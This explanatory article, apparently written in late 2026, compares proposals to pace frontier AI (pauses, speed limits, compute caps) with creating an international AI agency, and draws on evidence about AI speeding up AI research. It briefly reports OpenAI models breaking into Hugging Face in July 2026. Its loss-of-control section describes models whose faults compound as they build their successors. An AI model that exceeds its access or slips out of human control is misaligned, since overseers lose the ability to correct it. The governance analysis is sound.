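# Slowing frontier AI by international agreement, compared with creating an international AI agency

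## Background: frontier AI, the race to build it, and two kinds of proposal

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. In late 2026 these models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and a few others. They read and write text and computer code, and they increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since 2023 researchers, companies and campaigners have put forward two kinds of proposal for governing frontier AI across borders. Under the first, several developers or states would accept a coordinated limit, which is a restriction on the pace or scale of frontier development that binds them all. The second would create an international AI agency, a standing body of states with some power to set standards, inspect, certify, research or advise.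 Public debate often treats the two as one, partly because some draft treaties contain both.

The level of ability that counts as "frontier" has risen quickly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay of June 2026, gives that length as about four minutes for a Claude model released in March 2024, an hour and a half for one released a year later, and twelve hours for one released a year after that. A treaty that defined the frontier by a fixed level of ability would go out of date within months. Drafters have therefore tended to use the resources that go into making a model, which are easier to count.

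### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. At the start the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. The developer collects a huge body of text and code and has the model predict it one token at a time (a token is roughly a short word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out how each parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly. In a second phase, the developer gives the model tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs that must pass a set of tests, and adjusts the parameters to make success more likely.

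Both phases run on specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them, in data centres whose wiring lets the chips work as one machine. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For the first phase, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to work out the adjustment. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data, both round numbers, would need about 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 30,000 chips would train it in about 96 days, and 15,000 chips would take twice as long. A capacity cap, which is a ceiling on a physical input such as chips, training compute or data centre power, relies on this arithmetic.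 It limits ability imperfectly because better methods get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed ceiling would slow progress without necessarily stopping it.

After training a model, the developer, and sometimes an outside evaluator, tests whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons and whether it behaves as its makers intended. The developer then releases it, usually as a paid service that runs on the company's own computers. Some developers instead publish the model's parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Nobody can recall these "open-weight" models once the parameters are public.

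The US government has intervened most visibly at the release stage. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another and split it into restricted tiers. But a company can use a model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered one of the two OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a research prototype that the company says it never meant for the public.

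Diffusion, the spread of released models into workplaces, schools and homes, happens on a different timescale from frontier development. Anthropic argues that even if abilities froze at the level of mid-2026, large changes would follow as organisations learned to use what they already had, and that a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. If that is even roughly right, a limit on building new models would leave much of AI's effect on daily life in place, at least for some years. This matters for the arguments about jobs and young people, which are often about diffusion.

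### Who builds it

Few organisations can afford such training runs. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind), followed by Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, is mainly a supplier to these companies rather than a competitor. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Their best models are some months behind the best American ones, and many are open-weight.

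*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time. A company in that position loses a great deal by falling behind, and it sees new releases from its rivals every few weeks.

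An international agreement to slow frontier AI would need few parties, because the American and Chinese governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers, but it would need both governments. If only the American companies slowed down, the size of their lead over China would determine how long they could do so before they were no longer at the frontier.

### AI that does AI research

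Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A company may hand over this research gradually, starting with the coding, then the running of experiments, then the choice of which experiments to run. A model can design its successor without people only once the company has handed over all of these.

Anthropic's essay gives the most detailed public account of how far one company had gone by the spring of 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it counts lines of code, not their value. A test that the company repeats with each new model provides stronger evidence. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and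 must make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. The best Claude model achieved an average speedup of threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Judgement about what to try next was less advanced. Anthropic showed Claude the work leading up to 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful path, and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how things turned out, judged the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researchers had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, Claude's suggestions won only about 20% of the time. These are a company's measurements of its own product, with that product as the judge. They support the conclusion that by early 2026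 AI could carry out well-defined research faster than people, while people still mostly decided what was worth doing.

Even partial automation can speed up AI development a lot, but the steps that haven't been sped up limit the overall pace. Anthropic points to this limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law, and human review of code had become such a bottleneck at the company. In June Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. By September its chief executive was more alarmed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing role in building the next generation. OpenAI's leaders likewise wrote, in a post quoted by Gizmodo, that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

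As research speeds up, calendar time stops being a steady measure of progress for international agreements. If research speeds up fourfold, a three-month lag behind a rival represents as much progress as a one-year lag did at the old speed. A six-month delay would also hold back much more progress than in 2023. And as people do less of the research, its pace depends more on the supply of computing power, which makes chips and data centres more natural things to limit.

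### Pace and oversight

How fast should developers build frontier AI? Who should oversee that work internationally? An answer to one does not settle the other.

Slowing frontier AI and creating an international AI agency are separate proposals, and states could adopt either one alone. For example, the United States and China could agree that for one year neither will let a company begin a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Each would send its own inspectors to the other's data centres and use its own intelligence services to look for hidden ones. This would slow development without creating an agency. Alternatively, a hundred states could set up an agency whose staff visit every frontier developer each quarter, test the newest models and publish what they find. If the agency had no power to delay anything, the companies could continue at full speed.

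Both arrangements have precedents in nuclear history. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and inspected each other to verify this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, inspects nuclear material in countries that continue to build reactors, and helps them do so. Advocates of an AI agreement cite both precedents, sometimes together, so it helps to ask which arrangement they have in mind.

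The same distinction applies to the events of 2026. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact that, as Basu reported, calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. This is a limited form of oversight, since it is national and largely controlled by the companies, and the pact does not call for a slowdown. Amodei's September plan includes both oversight and slowing. Its first step is embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. This step alone would not slow progress. Later steps would limit the rate of progress, and they need coordination among companies and then among governments.

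Some proposals combine limits on AI development with an international agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, sets out each in a separate article and links them by presuming that any development that breaches the limits without the agency's authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

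Such joint designs are practical because a limit requires some form of oversight. Anthropic notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Someone also has to carry out verification, meaning the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The overseer need not be an international agency, since two governments could adjudicate between themselves, as they did with missiles, and an agency could be created without any limit.

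### From 2023 to autumn 2026

- **March 2023:** An open letter asks AI developers for a six-month pause.
- **May 2023:** OpenAI's leaders propose an international agency on the model of the IAEA.
- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI.
- **July 2026:** More than 1,200 AI company employees ask Washington for tools to pace development.
- **September 2026:** The United States and China agree to an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
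- **November 2026:** In Shenzhen, Trump opposes global AI rules and Xi urges safety coordination.

The White House announced the September agreement as a Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing announced it as an AI Dialogue. The names differ because President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and had proposed replacing it with "Super Intelligence". A few days after the agreement, he ordered the federal government to make the change. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are otherwise nearly identical. In most other writing, "superintelligence" means only AI that far exceeds human ability.

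The leading companies changed their position over this period. The most powerful people in the industry did not sign the 2023 pause letter, as TIME observed that year. Soon afterwards, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, but it did not call for any particular measure. In September 2026, Amodei explicitly called for a slower pace. According to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

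Amodei explains the change by saying that a pause in 2023 would have given researchers time but nothing useful to do with it, because that year's models were too weak to show the failures that researchers now need to study. This argument has some merit, but Amodei heads a company that kept building throughout, and those years could also have gone into working out how one country might check another's data centres. He still does not endorse the 2023 letter. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and asked for legal limits on its speed instead.

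## Ban, pause, pacing, speed limit: what slowing down can mean

Amodei rejects a pause and asks for a speed limit in the same essay, which is consistent because the two are different rules. A ban prohibits building a class of system and has no fixed end date. A pause halts a defined kind of development for a set time or until some condition is met. Under pacing, development continues at a deliberately reduced rate so that safety work and oversight can keep up. A speed limit is a form of pacing that sets how soon one model generation may follow another, or how large the step between them may be. Capacity caps instead limit the inputs to development.

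People on all sides use "slowing down AI" to mean a ban, a pause, pacing or a speed limit, and they often misunderstand each other as a result. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. Opponents therefore accuse its advocates of wanting things they do not want, and advocates promise benefits that would never arrive. A proposal is definite enough to argue about once it specifies what it limits, what starts and ends the limit, whom it binds and whether those parties may decline.

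### Halting development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Outsiders had to be able to verify the pause. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They expected labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and said other AI development could continue.

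"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 but did not define "more powerful", and a developer cannot be sure how powerful a model will be before training it. Every frontier model of late 2026 is far beyond GPT-4, so the same rule applied today would stop all frontier training.

In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This conditional ban differs from the 2023 pause mainly because it would continue until both conditions were met, whereas labs could have resumed training after six months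 unless someone extended the pause. The signatories did not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

The statement also concerns a kind of system that nobody has built. Companies could keep training stronger models until they came close to building it, and somebody would have to decide at what point they had to stop.

Some companies had promised conditional pauses of their own. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders reminded them of this in a letter, which the industry commentator Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to build bigger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would halt further development if its models reached a "critical" level of capability before strong safeguards were in place. Sanders argued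 that AI had now reached that level and told the companies to stop. OpenAI had just invoked its critical threshold for a model called Astra. According to Mowshowitz, the company locked the model down and took extra precautions, but had no interest in an extended pause. The episode shows that a conditional pause may never take effect if the company that would have to stop also decides whether the condition holds.

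### Asking for the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that frontier lab employees signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter proposes no limit, threshold, start date or end date, and it binds nobody. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* describes it as "not a call to change the pace of development now".

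That modesty helps explain the broad support. People who think a slowdown is urgent can sign, and so can people who doubt it will ever be needed but would like the option. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text as companies, and OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Still, most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening of publication, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which found that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind together. The signatories were disproportionately senior.

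The letter also left "pace" undefined. A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a slowdown, defined pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level gets built within a given jurisdiction (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). A temporary halt could count as pacing under this definition, since it also changes when the AI gets built. Amodei uses the word more narrowly.

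State lawmakers went further than the employees, though they too left the terms open. On 3 September 2026, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The labs would negotiate the framework among themselves, third parties would verify it, and it would last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. The lawmakers did not suggest what rate the labs should agree on. They expect AI to move faster than governments can, so they presented the framework as a stopgap that should not replace state, federal or international action.

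### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay outlines three steps, which need not come in order. The first is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted without waiting for its rivals. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This needs government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. In the third, the United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Pacing, as Amodei describes it, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training. Amodei gives no figure for the rate, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability,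 used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In November he turned the outline into five principles for American legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Most concern oversight. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness, according to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

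The other two principles would directly restrict development. One sets capability thresholds. Parekh's summary in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) is that the law would block the training or deployment of models that cross a threshold without matching gains in safety and security. This is in effect a conditional pause for a particular company. The other principle is a speed limit, under which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for a period "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

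Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work immediately. Parekh notes that Amodei calls this and the company's other voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to the pressure on Anthropic to balance safety with investors' demands and the race with its rivals.

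### How much time a speed limit buys

A waiting period of 60 days does not simply add 60 days to each model generation, because the company can carry on its research with the previous model. Suppose research would go k times as fast with the new model as with the old one. The work that fills the wait would then have taken only 1/k of the time with the new model, so:

time lost per generation ≈ length of the wait × (1 − 1/k)

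A 60-day wait delays research by 30 days if the new model would double the speed of research, and by between five and six days if it would increase it by only a tenth. The rule therefore has little effect while each model helps only a little with the next, and slows research more as AI takes over more of the work. These delays add up over successive generations.

More detailed estimates give similar results. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Eli Lifland, who works on the model, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months,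 and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively.

These are medians from wide distributions, and the two analyses share one model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the legal wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Even with these assumptions, the delay is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. He may expect the thresholds, or later extensions of the wait, to add the remaining time.

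The wording of the rule matters as much as the number of days. If the wait covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company might release a series of small improvements and claim that none was significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a draft rule that would prevent this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. The developer would send an auditor a fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release a single named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

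Under this rule the developer may continue to train the model during the wait. The stricter alternative would also block the next round of training. The draft rejects it partly because developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and partly because better methods would pile up unused. A company with a backlog of such methods might make a sudden jump in capability once it could train again.

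A wait could also be indefinite. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo, distinguishes a lag from a freeze. A lag lets companies use a model for AI research once it reaches a certain age. Under a freeze, companies may not use any model above a chosen level of ability for AI research until somebody raises that level.

### Limiting what goes in

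In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on his blog Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. Inspectors could check compliance from space. Other countries could join and might be allowed to build more so that they could serve their own populations. Wenger admits that the measure is coarse, but argues that it would still cause a significant delay because recursive self-improvement depends heavily on massive additions of capacity. He doesn't specify a number of gigawatts or an end date.

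Wenger calls the result a "negotiated pause", but companies could keep training on the data centres they have. They could also replace old chips with more efficient ones. If new chips do twice as many operations per watt, a company can double its training compute without drawing more power. Wenger's proposal to keep accounts of chips and memory as well as buildings would help detect this, but the agreement would also need a ceiling on chips.

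*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes a different kind of cap, which would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In its example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company keeps its chips and can earn more from them in the short run. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of explosive progress by a year, several times the delay the same group expects from the 60-to-90-day wait. They still consider the cap insufficient on its own, and want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place.

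### The terms side by side

| Proposal | What it limits | Start and end | Whom it binds | Voluntary or compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once; at least six months | All AI labs | Voluntary, with a government moratorium as the fallback |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No start date; ends with scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Everyone, by implication | Compulsory |
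| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | None | Nobody | A request to the US government |
| Bores and colleagues, September 2026 | The pace of frontier development, on terms the labs negotiate | At once; until safety demonstrably overtakes capability | All frontier labs | Voluntary, with outside verification |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The "rate of unchecked AI progress", with no figure | Not stated | Companies in democracies, then other states if possible | Evaluators voluntary at Anthropic; the rest needs governments |
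| Amodei, November 2026: speed limit | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | A new model of that kind; perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency may extend | US companies at or near the frontier | Compulsory |
| Amodei, November 2026: thresholds | Training or deploying models above set capability levels | Crossing a threshold; until safety and security catch up | US companies at or near the frontier | Compulsory |
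| Anthropic's own wait, November 2026 | Using its newest model to improve later ones | End of training; 14 days | Anthropic | Voluntary |
| Wenger, 2026 | Additional data centre capacity, in gigawatts | On agreement; no end date | The United States and China, with others invited | Compulsory once agreed |

The waiting periods are the most exact of the 2026 terms, and they come from a proposed American law and one company's policy. The proposals that would cover China are much vaguer. Wenger's omits the figure it depends on, and Amodei's third step is an intention to negotiate.

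### A hard case: the model that designs its successor

Suppose a company finished training its best model four months ago and now uses thousands of copies of it to design a successor. The copies propose changes to the training method, write the code, run small experiments and decide which results to pursue. The company then trains the successor on the same chips, with the same number of operations as last time, and gets a much stronger model.

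Wenger's cap does not cover this, because the company needs no new data centre. A simple ceiling on the training compute of each model would not cover it either, as long as the company had stayed under the ceiling the first time. How much this matters depends on how far better methods can substitute for more hardware. Anthropic's speed test with Claude suggests that the gains can be large on a narrow, well-defined task. Wenger would reply that inventing better methods for frontier models takes many experiments, which need chips. If he is right, the company's progress would slow after a while.

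The cap that Larsen and Dean propose would limit research done by copies of a model even if the company used no more compute than before, because the copies and their experiments both use compute. If the company used 64% of its compute to make models more capable last year, a 15% cap would force it to cut that amount by more than three quarters.

Under Amodei's speed limit, the company could use its current model to design a successor now, because the model is four months old and a wait of 60 or 90 days has already passed. If it had finished the model last week, it would have to wait, but it could use an older model for the design work in the meantime. The wait would apply again when the successor is ready and the company wants to use it to design a third model. A speed limit therefore slows the cycle without forbidding any step in it, whereas a freeze would forbid the design work outright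 if the current model were above the chosen level.

His threshold principle could stop the successor whatever hardware the company used, because it depends on what the model can do. The company would have to assess the risks before training began, and the government could refuse permission. But officials would be judging a model that did not yet exist, designed by a process few people had followed in detail. Lifland supports giving the government this power because the alternative is to trust the companies, but he expects disputes over judgement calls, given the current state of risk assessment. He would rather cap research compute, which auditors can count.

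Under the 2023 letter, the company could not train the successor for six months, because it would be more powerful than GPT-4. The letter does not cover design work, so the copies could spend the six months improving their plans, and the company could then train a better successor than it would have built at the start. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while its research goes on. Lifland's group calculates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. The estimate covers one company and a short delay, so it cannot simply be scaled up, but it suggests that a halt to large training runs would delay dangerous capabilities less in 2026 than it would have in 2023, when people did nearly all the research.

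The Statement on Superintelligence applies only if the successor would be superintelligent. A company that built several generations this way might not know which one was superintelligent until it had built it. The remaining texts do not settle the case. The employees had this situation in mind when they wrote about automated AI development, but they asked for tools, not a rule. A pacing framework of the kind Bores and colleagues want would cover this case only if the labs chose to include it. Amodei's September plan would at least ensure that embedded evaluators knew what the company was doing.

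### Why supporters of one limit oppose another

People disagree about slowing down partly because they measure it against different baselines. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the employees' letter, says that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate". They expect automated research to cause a sharp acceleration, which they want to moderate. Someone who thinks today's rate is already dangerous would not call this slowing down. Another OpenAI signatory, quoted by Mowshowitz under the name viemccoy, is against stopping and promises to fight any permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, signed because the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". All three could sign the letter only because it doesn't specify how they would use the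 tools.

People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may see that compromise as a defect. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt, welcomed the letter's admission that society may need to buy time. But he objected that "security measures" are useless against machines that improve themselves beyond human ability, and that the phrase makes the problem sound like an ordinary engineering task. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter understates the danger, but defends its vagueness as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

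Amodei opposes a general pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He accepts some halts. His company has postponed a training run and temporarily stopped the general release of new frontier models, and his threshold principle would let the government stop a rival's training. But he rejects a halt that applies to everyone regardless of what a particular model can do or how well its developer has secured it. Leicht worries that the world might pause and then have to resume from a worse position.

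Lifland shares Amodei's fear of losing to China but draws a different conclusion. He thinks learning how to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, not one or two. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown cannot provide enough time and an international agreement probably has to. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He nonetheless welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice.

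The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a driver in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who proposes to go a little slower. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 50. Because of the 14 days, he revised the 50 to about 85. The comparison is persuasive if the driver learns nothing about the road on the way, because then only stopping helps. But Amodei believes that researchers learn a great deal from today's models about where the danger lies, and that a moderate delay gives them time to use what they learn.

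## The argument from loss of control

Amodei and Häggström disagree about how much to slow down, but they fear the same thing: that people will lose control of AI, in the sense that they can no longer steer, constrain or stop it. Most calls for a coordinated limit rest on this fear. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI is speeding up AI research.
2. The abilities of AI systems could therefore grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them.
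3. The resulting harm could be catastrophic.
4. Developers and governments can turn extra time into safety.
5. A slowdown costs less than the risk it removes.

A person can accept that the danger is real and still doubt that a slowdown would reduce it, or would reduce it enough to justify its downsides. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, take roughly this position in an essay for the blog Noahpinion. They want the US government to prepare now for a slowdown but impose one only if serious risks appear.

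### Premise 1: AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's June essay, which reported its code counts and speed test, also included a survey of 130 employees on its research teams. In March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest Claude model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In a trial in early 2025, open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial later that year with some of the same programmers, they took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The real gain could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

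Counting code raises a different problem, since writing code is only part of research. In a July note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much more productive researchers become when they produce more code. He assumed that they spent half their time coding before AI arrived, and used a standard economic formula in which coding and other work can partly replace each other. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and further if much of the new code is padding. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

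The best evidence comes from outsiders who saw Anthropic's internal data. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining unreleased models, computing budgets and staff numbers, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is based on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

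These numbers are less reliable than they look. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers cannot check why METR credits AI with so much.

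Doubling the overall rate of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) gives the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

- Models improve because companies use more computation and because researchers find better methods. If the growth of computation stays the same, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
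- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup of the work must be the square of the speedup in methods, which gives four to nine times.
- The easiest discoveries go first, so sustaining the faster pace takes more effort each month. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve times. Applying the same steps in reverse to Kwa's figure would give overall progress only 1.3 to 1.5 times the old pace. But he used data from the spring, and much may have changed by October.

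In the AI Futures Project's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They based this on METR's doubling and its 80% share, and made no new measurement. Three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. All the authors now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, in 2027 a company will have AI researchers it would rather keep than the best human team. They put the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their simpler extrapolations date the automated researcher to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion does not depend on one model. But METR's estimate influenced it more than any other evidence, and if that estimate is too high, the forecasts are probably too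 early.

#### Objection: bottlenecks may keep automated research slow

Fist and Khan list several things that could hold AI progress to its current rate even as companies automate more of the research: a shortage of computing power for experiments, a shortage of data, diminishing returns to research effort, and a failure of skills learned on mathematics and code to carry over to messier work. They also note that an independent index kept by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures, but it began in 2024, when people developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

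Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through brilliant new ideas. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which current models do well. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones. Mowshowitz (2026) treats this as the report's second main finding, alongside the doubling, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

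The objection concerns whether AI's speedup of AI research will lead to further speedup. It does not undermine the claim that AI is already speeding up the research, which several kinds of evidence now support. A company working at twice its old pace makes two years of progress in one, which would strain oversight but leave people time to react. The forecasts of superhuman AI within a year or so depend on the pace continuing to rise, and so far only about a year of data from one company supports that.

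### Premise 2: Capability could outrun control

Faster research could weaken control in two ways. Fist and Khan point out that it makes dangerous abilities arrive sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for each, and that it can reduce human oversight, because people take part in fewer steps. The loss of oversight is worse if the models doing the research have faults. Anthropic describes a future in which the occasional misbehaviour of today's models compounds as they build their successors, growing "more frequent but less understood" until people lose control.

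That has not happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The main evidence that control is weak even at the present pace is an incident at OpenAI that same month.

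#### The Hugging Face incident

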